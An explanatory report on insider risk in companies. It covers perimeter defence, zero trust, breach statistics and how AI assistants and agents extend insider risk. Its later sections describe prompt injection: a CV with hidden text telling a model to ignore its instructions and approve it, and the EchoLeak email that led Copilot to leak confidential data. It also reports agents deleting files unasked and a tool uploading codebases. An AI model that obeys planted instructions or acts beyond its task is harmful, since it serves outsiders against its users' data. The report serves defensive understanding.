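# Enterprise security against misuse from inside: telling deliberate from accidental misuse of access by people and AI agents

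## What is perimeter defence, and who counts as an insider?

Enterprise security means protecting an organisation's computer systems and data from theft, damage and misuse. Companies long relied mainly on perimeter defence, which blocks outsiders at the edge of the company network and largely trusts whatever is inside. An insider is a person or program with authorised access to an organisation's systems or data, so perimeter defence lets insiders through by design. Insider risk is the chance that an insider's access causes harm, deliberately or by accident. An employee might steal data or sabotage a system, but might also email a spreadsheet to the wrong address. AI systems can do the same kinds of damage now that companies give them access to their data and tools.

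### A trusted inside and an untrusted outside

A company's private network connects its own machines, such as desktop computers and the servers that hold files and databases. Where that network meets the internet, the company places a firewall, a device or program that controls traffic between networks. Data travels in small packets, each carrying the address it came from, the address it is going to and a number that indicates the kind of service it is for. The firewall checks these details against a list of rules, then passes or drops the packet. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to block all traffic, inbound or outbound, that no rule expressly permits. Such rules might let people on the internet reach the company's public website but not its customer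 database.

When staff in the accounts department query the database they need, the request travels between two machines behind the firewall, so the firewall at the edge never inspects it. For the same reason, an attack from one internal machine on another often misses the network firewall (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009). Designers had by then begun to add firewalls inside the network, for instance around accounting or personnel systems, so the picture of one wall around one trusted space is a simplification. It was still accurate enough eleven years later that *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) listed attackers' ability to move unhindered from machine to machine once past the edge as a basic weakness of perimeter security. The alternative it describes, zero trust, checks every request on its own merits and trusts no network location, so "insiders are not automatically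 trusted", as *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

Remote login extends the inside of the perimeter to wherever staff are working. An employee in a hotel room is outside the firewall and usually connects through a virtual private network, or VPN. Software on her laptop contacts a gateway at the edge of the company's network, often part of the firewall, and she proves who she is. The laptop and gateway then set up what NIST (2009) describes as a tunnel, a connection that uses cryptography to keep others from reading or altering what passes through it. Some gateways also run a "health check" on the laptop, looking for recent security updates or the date of the last virus scan, and give a machine that fails only limited access. Administrators can restrict which users reach which systems over the VPN. Without such limits, the laptop in the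 hotel can reach much the same systems as a computer at headquarters.

American Superconductor, an energy company in Massachusetts, kept its most valuable software, which controlled wind turbines, on a separate server in Europe and sharply limited who could access it. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2024), people at its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, got the source code by enticing an Austria-based employee who had access to the server. In March 2011 Sinovel began refusing shipments. American Superconductor's market value fell from over $1 billion at the start of that year to about $87 million in late 2015, and its workforce shrank from more than 900 to about 250. The theft alone doesn't explain the decline, because Sinovel had brought in over 70 percent of revenue and American Superconductor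 had been slow to look for other customers. But tighter rules against outsiders would not have prevented the theft, because the man who took the code was one of the few people authorised to access it.

### One employee, one customer file

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company, working from home, opens the file of one customer.

Before the file appears, the company's systems run two separate checks. One of them, authentication, checks who is asking. The claims handler types a username and password, and perhaps a code from a small hardware token. These are her credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that unlocks access by giving a system evidence of who is asking. The check establishes only that the person at the keyboard holds the claims handler's credentials. That person is usually the claims handler, but is sometimes someone else.

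Authorisation establishes what she may do. The system looks up the permissions attached to her account, called her privileges. They might let her read and edit claims files for her own region, but not delete them or view the payroll. Privileges vary widely within a company. A systems administrator may be able to create accounts, change other people's permissions and shut colleagues out without breaking into anything. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny others control over parts of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among its examples of harm by trusted staff.

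The claims handler passes both checks, the file opens, and the server logs her account name, the file number and the time. She may be settling the customer's claim, looking up a former partner's new address or copying details to sell, or she may have clicked on the wrong name in a list of search results. The log entry is identical in every case, and she passes both checks each time because neither authentication nor authorisation tests what the access is for.

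### Who is an insider?

US government policy defines an insider solely by access. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the presidential order of October 2011 that created an interagency Insider Threat Task Force and the national policy that followed in November 2012. The policy defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, which can be a building, a network, a set of records or other people. The insider threat is that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The task force's later guide for companies and universities, which includes the American Superconductor story, keeps the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly" but replaces the United States with the person's organisation.

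The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies as well as government, uses the same three words in the definition for its own department, but its general definition is broader. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, repair staff and people who merely know the firm's pricing or plans. It also includes former employees, whom the 2012 wording leaves out. The difference matters because the task force warns that people who have left can be just as destructive in their first one to three months away as they were while employed. A former employee whose account nobody has closed is the awkward case, because they still have access after the job has ended.

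CISA's examples of insider incidents range from accidental to deliberate. Some employees cause one by accident, such as by mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor, or by unknowingly opening an infected attachment. Others do so on purpose, such as by sabotaging equipment because a colleague got a promotion they wanted. Employees who know the rules but ignore them, for instance by holding a secure door open for a stranger, fall in between. MITRE's *Human-Focused Insider Threat Types* divides non-malicious insiders into negligent, mistaken and outsmarted.

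The definition therefore doesn't require malice, and researchers have moved the same way. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) explain in the seventh edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* that they updated their definition of insider threat to include unintentional harm. They also distinguish between two terms that people often use interchangeably. An insider threat is the potential for someone with access to do damage, while insider risk is how likely that damage is and how much it would cost. Assessing risk lets a company rank a careless payroll clerk against a vengeful engineer and decide where to spend its money.

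The broad definition suits a company planning its defences, because a customer list that reaches a competitor does the same harm however it got there. It is much less useful for working out how many people mean harm, since a count of "insider incidents" may include both typing errors and espionage. Evidence can also be skewed towards deliberate misuse. The collection behind the Carnegie Mellon guide holds over 3,000 incidents, but it would include few honest mistakes because the perpetrator in each case was convicted of a crime or found liable in a civil action.

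A thief who has the claims handler's password is an outsider, because the insurance company never authorised the thief, even though every system in the building will treat the thief as the claims handler. Practitioners often count this as an insider incident anyway. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, where "compromised" means that someone else has taken over the account. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, says that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. Both companies sell tools for managing access, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Booth's point still holds, because a valid login doesn't prove who is using the account or what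 they intend.

A single incident can also involve both an outside attacker and an insider. If the thief got the password by tricking the claims handler with a fake login page, the thief is an outside attacker and she is an insider who did harm unwittingly. The American Superconductor employee, by contrast, had legitimate access and knowingly passed the code to outsiders. CISA calls this kind of case a collusive threat.

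### When the one with access is software

These definitions all date from a time when only humans could be insiders. Whether AI software fits them depends on what it can do, and the useful distinction is between an assistant and an agent.

An AI assistant responds to what a person gives it. For example, a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a chat window, the assistant drafts a reply, and she decides whether to send it. Harm can still occur, but only through what she shares with the assistant or does with its answer. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception to the department's rules. The chatbot had no access to the agency's files and received the documents only because someone with access uploaded them.

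An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. A claims handler might tell one to clear the week's backlog of address changes. The agent's underlying model receives the task and a description of the available tools, such as a file search, a form for editing records and an email account. The model requests the use of a tool, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, and the process repeats until it signals that the task is finished. The agent may open two hundred customer files along the way without the claims handler looking at any of them. In practice, the line between agents and AI assistants blurs, because an assistant that can search company documents already uses somebody's access to read them, even if it changes nothing.

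An agent, like a person, needs credentials to open a customer file. It often gets them through delegated access, in which a person or company passes access to an agent so that it can act on their behalf. The claims handler signs in and approves a request for permission, and the claims system issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents with each request. A careful set-up limits the token to certain files and a certain period. Alternatively, the company creates an account for the agent itself, with its own key and privileges. An agent that runs on someone's computer may also be able to use whatever passwords, keys and open sessions it finds there, though nobody decided to grant them. How the agent gets access affects what an investigator can learn later. Under delegated access, the log may show only that the claims handler's account opened two hundred files. If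 the agent has its own account, the log at least separates its actions from hers.

AI agents already have access to sensitive material. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, report that agents created by US military personnel on the platform GenAI.mil may work with the defence department's most sensitive unclassified data. They note that most official frameworks define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so programs built on those definitions may not cover AI. CISA's latest revision of its insider threat guide, published on 9 September 2026, doesn't solve this problem, because its new material on AI, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. Booth, at SailPoint, already counts AI agents as insiders.

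Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. This is fair as a claim about access and damage, since a deleted database does the same harm whoever deleted it, and it is easy to accept because the official definitions never required malice. It doesn't follow that an agent has motives like an employee's, or that it will misbehave at work as some models have in tests, and they caution that conduct in contrived experiments may not carry over to real use. An agent can also go wrong in a way that has only a loose human parallel, by following instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads, which is known as prompt injection. The company's own agent then uses its valid access to serve the outsider's aim.

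When a person or an AI agent misuses valid access, a defender has to detect the misuse and judge whether it was deliberate. Detection is hard because the act has passed every check and looks just like thousands of others.

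## Why did defence move inside, and how large is the risk there?

Doubts about perimeter defence are nearly as old as the firewall. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace them to 1990, when Bill Cheswick described the gateway he had built between AT&T's private network and the early internet as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". Four years later, a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, recorded the concern that firewalls gave companies a false sense of security and made them lax about protecting what was behind them. Companies still bought firewalls, and the workshop's explanation was that guarding one gateway is much less work than properly configuring thousands of different machines.

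### From the Jericho Forum to zero trust

In 2003, security chiefs from large companies, including Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered Bank, founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against relying on the network perimeter for security. They named it after the biblical city whose walls fell, and called their cause "de-perimeterisation".

They began with the state of existing firewalls. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, recalled that AstraZeneca had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules, none of them documented. Without knowing what the rules are for, nobody can be sure what a firewall lets through. Growing use of encryption also meant that firewalls could inspect less of the traffic. Simmonds called the border a sieve that stopped little besides amateurs and crude attempts to flood a network.

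Companies were also deliberately opening their networks to the outside. Oil companies needed data from the firms that carried out their seismic surveys, and had staff working on other companies' premises. A bank entering a new country could open over the public internet at once or wait perhaps a year for a private line. The Jericho Forum's *Visioning White Paper* (2005) therefore called for security that would work over open networks. The forum listed misuse by insiders among its concerns, but companies' need to work with outsiders drove the move to defence inside the network at least as much as fear of their own staff did.

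The forum used cash machines as a model for what should replace the wall. Some machines hold their banknotes in a canister that sprays ink over them if a thief forces it open. The stained notes are worthless to the thief, so the bank no longer needs to fortify each machine so heavily. In the 2001 paper that coined the word "de-perimeterised", Jon Measham of Royal Mail drew the lesson that defenders should protect the thing of value itself and worry less about the space around it. Encryption does this for data by making a stolen copy unreadable without the key, but it doesn't stop misuse by an employee who holds the key.

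The forum drew on the experience of a few dozen multinationals, whose networks were far more complex than most. Its members were also customers who wanted different products, and Simmonds remembered telling suppliers about "thirty global organizations with whopping great budgets". Even so, later events supported the forum's view. When it closed in 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the industry consortium The Open Group, called de-perimeterisation an established fact, citing cloud computing and employees' use of their own devices at work.

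By then John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, had given the idea a catchier name, "zero trust", in two 2010 papers. Spencer and Pizio find little in the papers that was technically new, and Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. They also point out that he presented the chewy centre as something the profession had wanted, when Cheswick had meant it as a warning. But Kindervag did have insiders in mind. He wanted companies to monitor traffic inside the network as well as at its edge, and expected that staff who knew about the monitoring would be "less tempted to do things that are questionable".

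Google showed that a very large company could work this way. In December 2009 it discovered that intruders, whom it traced to China, had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. Its response included BeyondCorp, a redesign of how staff reach internal applications, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described in *BeyondCorp* (2014). Employees connect over the internet without a VPN. Access depends on who they are and whether they are using a device that Google manages and has in its inventory. Being in a Google office gives them no extra access. Few companies have Google's engineers, so its example doesn't show that the design is easy to adopt.

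The US government then made zero trust close to official policy. In 2020 Rose and colleagues set out a standard design for NIST, crediting the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. In May 2021 President Biden gave federal agency heads 60 days to plan their adoption of zero trust.

### One request through the NIST design

When the claims handler opens a customer's file from home, the design's three main parts process the request. A policy enforcement point in front of the claims system controls the connection, a policy engine decides whether to allow the request, and a policy administrator puts the decision into effect.

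Her laptop's request first reaches the enforcement point, which holds it and passes the details to the policy engine. The engine compares them with the company's rules. According to Borchert and colleagues, it considers her identity and role, the health and credentials of her laptop, and the sensitivity of the file. It may also use outside information, such as reports of attacks under way. If the request satisfies the rules, the engine approves it, and the policy administrator instructs the enforcement point to open a secure session between her laptop and the claims system. Or the rules might allow her only some of her usual access, for example when she connects from an unfamiliar network.

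The checking continues after the file opens. If her laptop shows signs of infection, the engine can withdraw its approval and the administrator has the connection closed. These instructions travel over a separate channel from the claims data. Rose and colleagues keep the decision separate from the connection, which makes the rules easier to enforce and leaves a record that auditors can follow.

With an unrestricted VPN, she could have reached much of the company's network after proving her identity once. Here, the system would check a request for the payroll separately and presumably refuse it. A thief who took over her laptop would face the same checks, so the design limits how far an intruder can move through the network.

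Like the simpler checks on the claims handler's password and privileges, these inputs don't show why she wants the file. Some versions of the design also consider past behaviour. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and might trigger an alert if her requests suddenly passed 100. Such an alert couldn't distinguish a thief from someone preparing for an audit, and one improper look at one record would never trigger it. The name "zero trust" is therefore misleading about employees, because the company has stopped trusting the network but still trusts the claims handler to use the file for the claim.

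### Cloud services make identity the boundary

When a company uses a cloud service, another firm runs the software and stores the data on its own machines, and the company's staff reach both over the internet. An insurer that moves its customer records to such a service no longer has them behind its firewall. A claims handler can open them from home without going through the insurer's network, and so can anyone else with valid credentials. Staff logins and permissions are now the main barrier between the records and everyone on the internet, which is why security staff call identity "the new perimeter".

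The cloud provider looks after the buildings and servers. The customer usually decides who has an account, how they prove their identity and what they may open, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents by the US telecoms company. Customers often do this badly. In one dataset, 37 percent of organisations had at least one administrator account on a cloud infrastructure service without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The figure for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other firms, was 14 percent. Thieves used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts in 2024, and Verizon suspects that most customers have since recognised the need for multifactor authentication.

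Excessive permissions are harder to fix than problems with multifactor authentication. Verizon found that suppliers fixed half the multifactor authentication problems in their cloud systems within about a month, while they took almost eight months to fix half the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Administrators can generally recognise a missing second login step, but they find it much harder to judge which of a cloud system's many fine-grained permissions an account can do without.

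Software holds cloud credentials too, and in August 2025 thieves exploited that on a large scale. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned an AI chat agent called Drift. Many of its customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the cloud service where they kept their sales and customer records. The connection used OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, so Drift held a token for each connected Salesforce account.

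A group that Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks as UNC6395 stole the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the group used them to enter a series of customers' Salesforce accounts and export large volumes of data. It didn't need the customers' staff to make any mistake during this period. Multifactor authentication at login didn't stop the group either, because a token represents permission that someone has already given, and a token of this kind generally works for whoever presents it.

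Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. On 28 August Google established that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email feature, which gave them limited access to some customers' Google Workspace accounts, so cutting only the Salesforce connections had been too narrow a response. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, though the number that lost data may well be lower.

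Zero trust could have helped here. Verizon traces a good number of the year's publicised cloud breaches through suppliers to weak authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers could have blocked requests from elsewhere, and a cap on exports would have reduced the loss. Neither rule would have exposed a thief working slowly from inside Drift's systems, because the thief's requests would have met the same conditions as Drift's own. The thieves were outsiders who had a trusted program's access for ten days.

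### How many breaches come from inside?

For its 2026 report, Verizon analysed more than 22,000 data breaches from the year to October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement agencies, insurers and security incident investigators. Insiders were responsible for 12 percent of the breaches, down from 18 percent a year earlier, and outsiders for 88 percent.

Most of the insiders meant no harm. Errors, such as sending records to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet, made up nearly 9 percent of all breaches. Misuse, where someone knowingly goes beyond what their access is for, made up just under 4 percent. In 60 percent of the misuse cases, the motive was convenience. Verizon's typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. A third of the misuse cases involved money, and about 4 percent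 each involved espionage or a grudge. By rough arithmetic, insiders seeking gain, revenge or something similar caused only about 1.5 percent of all breaches.

These percentages are probably an undercount. An insider who copies files she is entitled to open may go unnoticed, and Verizon reports that simply reviewing people's activity when they resign has uncovered numerous breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Verizon's definitions also lower the total. It counts a case as a breach only if data reached someone unauthorised, so an administrator who locks colleagues out of a network, as Terry Childs did in San Francisco, causes an "incident" and is left out of the percentages. Verizon also counts former employees as outsiders, whereas CISA counts them as insiders.

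The fall from 18 to 12 percent is weak evidence about how employees behaved. Verizon has expanded its bulk collection of data on espionage campaigns and on extortion and ransomware campaigns, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's files or lock up its systems. Adding thousands of attacks by outsiders lowers the insiders' share even if the number of insider cases stays the same or rises.

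The share of breaches that Verizon's summary attributes to insiders depends heavily on which cases come to light. Insiders account for 44 percent of breaches in public administration and 1 percent in retail. Part of that gap is real, since government offices send enormous amounts of mail and some of it goes to the wrong recipient. But insiders also account for 20 percent of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and only 1 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and office workers in Asia are unlikely to be twenty times more careful. Verizon cautions that disclosure laws and the location of its contributors affect what it sees of each region. Among small and medium-sized businesses, it attributes 100 percent of more than 7,000 breaches to outsiders. Employees there surely misaddress emails too, but those mistakes seldom reach anyone who would report them to Verizon.

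### Why other studies give such different figures

The best-known study of insider incidents, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), draws on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and covers 7,490 incidents. It attributes 53 percent of them to negligence, 27 percent to malicious insiders and 20 percent to credential theft. Taken at face value, its figure for malice is far higher than Verizon's one or two percent.

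Most of the difference lies in what each study counts.

| | Verizon | Ponemon Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages are shares of | All confirmed data breaches | Insider incidents only |
| Organisations covered | Any with a breach known to contributors | 354 that had at least one serious insider incident |
| Outsider using a stolen password | Counts as an outsider | Counts as an insider incident (20%) |
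| Carelessness and mistakes | Nearly 9% | 53% |
| Deliberate misuse | Just under 4%, most of it for convenience | 27% |

If a thief tricks the claims handler into revealing her password and steals the customer database, Verizon records an attack by an outsider. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, explains in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* that his study counts such cases as insider risk, under the label "imposter risk". Both choices are defensible, but a fifth of the study's insider total is the work of outsiders.

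With those cases removed, the two studies' results are closer. Carelessness outnumbers malice by about two to one in Ponemon's figures, and errors outnumber misuse by slightly more than that in Verizon's. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because the studies classify cases differently. Verizon counts an employee who emails work home under misuse, whereas Ponemon treats ignoring company policy as negligence. If Verizon's convenience cases were counted as carelessness, its ratio would be roughly seven to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* describes the negligent group as covering both people who ignore warnings from the IT department and people who press the wrong button. The studies agree that malice is the minority but not on how small a minority, which depends on how they classify someone who breaks a rule without wishing anyone harm.

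People arguing about insiders also often cite Verizon's "human element", which reached 62 percent of breaches in 2026. It measures how often somebody's unintentional act played a part, including falling for an outsider's trick. If a claims handler types her password into a fake login page and a thief uses it, the breach counts toward both the 62 percent and the 88 percent. Quoting the human element as the share of breaches caused by insiders therefore overstates the inside problem about fivefold.

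Surveys cause a different confusion, because many count organisations rather than incidents. A separate Ponemon Institute study, reported in BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*, found that 61 percent of organisations had suffered breaches involving files through negligent or malicious insiders over two years. A company with tens of thousands of employees would find it hard to avoid even one such breach in that time. The figure is compatible with insiders causing either a small or a large share of all breaches.

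Cost estimates vary even more than frequency estimates. The Ponemon Institute puts the average cost of a malicious insider incident at $742,125, while IBM puts it at $4.92 million, more than six times as much (Carrier Management, 2026). IBM studied data breaches, whereas Ponemon counted any incident that damages a company's data, networks or systems, and many of those are presumably small. In Ponemon's study, the average organisation spent $4.7 million a year on 6.3 malicious incidents, a total that Ponemon's summary at one point mislabels as the average cost "per malicious or criminal incidents". Insider incidents of all kinds cost the average organisation $19.5 million a year.

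DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the Ponemon study, and OPSWAT, another security company, paid for the survey of file breaches. Sponsors have little reason to fund a study that might find the problem small, though sponsorship doesn't make the figures false, and it's hard to see who else would pay for this work. On its web page for the study, DTEX advertises that companies with an insider risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. Ponemon Institute got that result by comparing organisations that may differ in many other ways. Verizon sells security services too, but its report's finding that insiders are a minor cause of breaches is unlikely to help sell insider-risk software.

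None of these percentages is a probability. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, warns that the presence of ransomware in 48 percent of breaches does not mean a 48 percent chance of being hit. Similarly, the 12 percent figure for insiders doesn't measure how likely a given employee is to misuse a file. Estimating that would require the base rate, meaning how common misuse is among all the activity being checked, and neither study counts the millions of times that people open files for ordinary work.

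### Outsiders still cause most breaches

A sceptic could argue from Verizon's numbers that moving defence inside was a mistake. If outsiders cause 88 percent of breaches, a company with a limited budget should spend most of it on keeping them out.

Neglecting outer defences because of zero trust would be a serious mistake. Leaving aside errors and misuse, the most common way into an organisation in the 2026 data was a flaw in its software, at 31 percent of breaches, compared with 13 percent for credential abuse. Prompt updates and firewalls that hide vulnerable servers from the internet stop many of these attacks before identity becomes relevant. The Jericho Forum included firewalls on its list of technologies to develop, mainly to protect individual devices, and never asked companies to discard them.

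Internal defence also protects against outsiders, so the argument fails when it treats employees as the only threat. Credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of those breaches but occurred at some stage in 39 percent. Outsiders who get in through a software flaw often then use someone's valid account, and from that point only controls inside the network can stop them. Internal defence is therefore worth having even if a company's staff are all honest and careful. Malicious insiders strengthen the case because, in Verizon's judgement, one can occasionally do more damage than an outside attack, particularly with privileged access.

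Watching everyone on the inside also has a drawback. Spencer and Pizio warn that a security system built on mistrust sets the security team and the staff against each other. They add that this fits poorly with research on industrial safety, which suggests that organisations become more reliable when they resist the urge to blame individuals for errors. The statistics lend some support to the warning, because most insiders a company catches will have made a mistake or taken a shortcut. An employee who expects to be treated as a suspect has good reason to keep quiet about the spreadsheet she has just sent to the wrong address, while the company could still do something about it.

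## How do AI assistants and agents change the risk from inside?

AI tools give employees new ways to make mistakes and take shortcuts. Companies are also letting AI agents act on their own with employees' access, and an outsider can sometimes steer an agent by sending it something to read.

### Company data in outside AI tools

A claims handler at an insurer has to read a long medical letter about a customer before a phone call, so she pastes it into the chatbot she uses at home and asks for a summary. The chatbot's provider now holds a copy of the customer's medical history. The insurer has no contract with the provider and may never learn that the copy exists.

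This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. It resembles Verizon's typical case of misuse, in which an employee emails files to a personal account to work from home. The claims handler was allowed to read the letter and was trying to do her job. Whether she knowingly broke a rule depends on whether anyone had told her about it.

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, drawing on the company's 2026 Data Security Index, reports that 29 percent of employees have used unapproved AI agents for work. The survey, conducted in July and August 2025, asked 1,725 data security leaders rather than employees in general, so the figure presumably reflects the leaders' impression of something that happens largely out of their sight. It also covers only agents, and pasting text into a chatbot may well be more common. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and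 cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports on a separate survey of over 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Bitdefender, in which nearly half lacked full visibility into shadow AI tools and personal work accounts.

Security teams are more concerned about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI-written phishing, according to an O'Reilly survey reported by Markovic (2026) in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. There is less evidence of actual harm. Palo Alto Networks, a large maker of firewalls, reports in *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* that generative AI traffic grew by over 890 percent and related data security incidents more than doubled in a year. If both figures cover the same period, incidents grew far more slowly than traffic.

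Pasting a letter is a single act, but an employee can also give an AI tool lasting access to her work email or files by clicking "allow". This issues a token, like the ones thieves stole from Drift, that works until someone revokes it, often long after she has stopped using the tool. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Nudge Security, which sells software for finding such connections, saw at least one to Anthropic's tools in 74 percent of its customers' organisations and at least one to OpenAI's in 67 percent. Employers presumably approved some of these connections, but in either case the data passes directly from one cloud service to another, so it never reaches the tools that scan a company's outgoing traffic for confidential material.

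### Files that too many people can open

Suppose in 2019 a personnel manager gave the whole company access to a salary spreadsheet because one colleague needed it that afternoon, then forgot to restrict it again. Nobody noticed for years because nobody outside the department knew the file existed.

Then the insurer introduces an AI assistant that answers questions from company documents. When an employee asks something, the assistant searches everything she has permission to open and adds passages that seem relevant to its model's input before answering. When the claims handler, who is thinking of applying for promotion, asks what team leaders earn, the assistant quotes the spreadsheet.

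Every permission check worked as the company had set it up. The salaries had stayed private because they were hard to find, and the assistant made them easy to find. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren’t creating security problems, they’re revealing them* describes how overly broad permissions build up: administrators copy them from one employee to the next, people change roles without losing their old access, and staff share files "temporarily" without anyone reviewing them later.

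That effort was also useful to investigators. An employee who found the spreadsheet in 2022 had probably gone looking for it, which was some evidence of her purpose. Once an assistant can bring it up in reply to an ordinary question, the fact that she saw it is much weaker evidence.

### Agents that work with an employee's access

Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one AI agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44 percent had more than ten. An agent often has no account of its own and uses the token or key of the employee who built it, so an agent that a sales manager sets up in the customer database can reach whatever the manager can. Markovic reports that it may keep that access after the manager moves to another job.

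Most employees can open far more than any one task requires. Companies tolerate this partly because people ignore most of what they could open and stop when something looks wrong. Agents are less predictable in this respect. In Zorz's (2026) interview, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at Immuta, which sells data access controls, says that an agent may use resources its user never meant it to touch and reach a goal by a route nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. An agent can also have more powerful tools than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of a personnel agent whose only job is to summarise CVs. If its builder also gives it a general-purpose scripting tool, it could send sensitive data out of the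 company.

Agents' speed makes these errors harder to contain. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security vendor. Respondents estimated that noticing an insider incident takes about seven hours and dealing with it takes eight more. In those roughly 15 hours, an agent that changed one customer record a minute, which is slow for software, would change about 900. A person could approve each change, but then the agent would save little work.

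Forty percent of organisations have trouble reconstructing what their agents did, according to a Palo Alto Networks report described by Pogorelec (2026) in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*. Lorica (2026) notes in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that agents have already deleted users' files without being asked and that a coding tool has reportedly uploaded entire codebases.

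### Outsiders who steer a trusted agent

An outsider can manipulate an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

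This works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one continuous text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in its basic design marks part of that text as a command and the rest as material to examine. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent that by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, because a language model does not separate commands from data.

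He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less access tricks into using its valid access for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to save certain output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to alter that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

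The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to require a program to present a specific permission for each file it writes to, so that a customer's request could succeed only with the customer's own authority. A conventional program can do this because its code tracks which input came from whom. A model reading mixed emails and instructions can't do so reliably, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

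In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker needed no account at the target company and only had to send an employee an email. The email read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot's search could pick up the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions, and its reply passed confidential details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

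Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. But researchers did this, and Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a theft was possible, but not how often such thefts happen. Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, where Microsoft says its security team has found several actors planting false entries in AI assistants' stored memories to influence their later answers.

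In an EchoLeak attack, the outsider never logs in. An employee asks Copilot a legitimate question, and Copilot searches files that she is entitled to read. CISA's phrase "wittingly or unwittingly" barely covers her, because she has done nothing that training could have taught her to avoid, whereas someone who types a password into a fake login page could have noticed the address.

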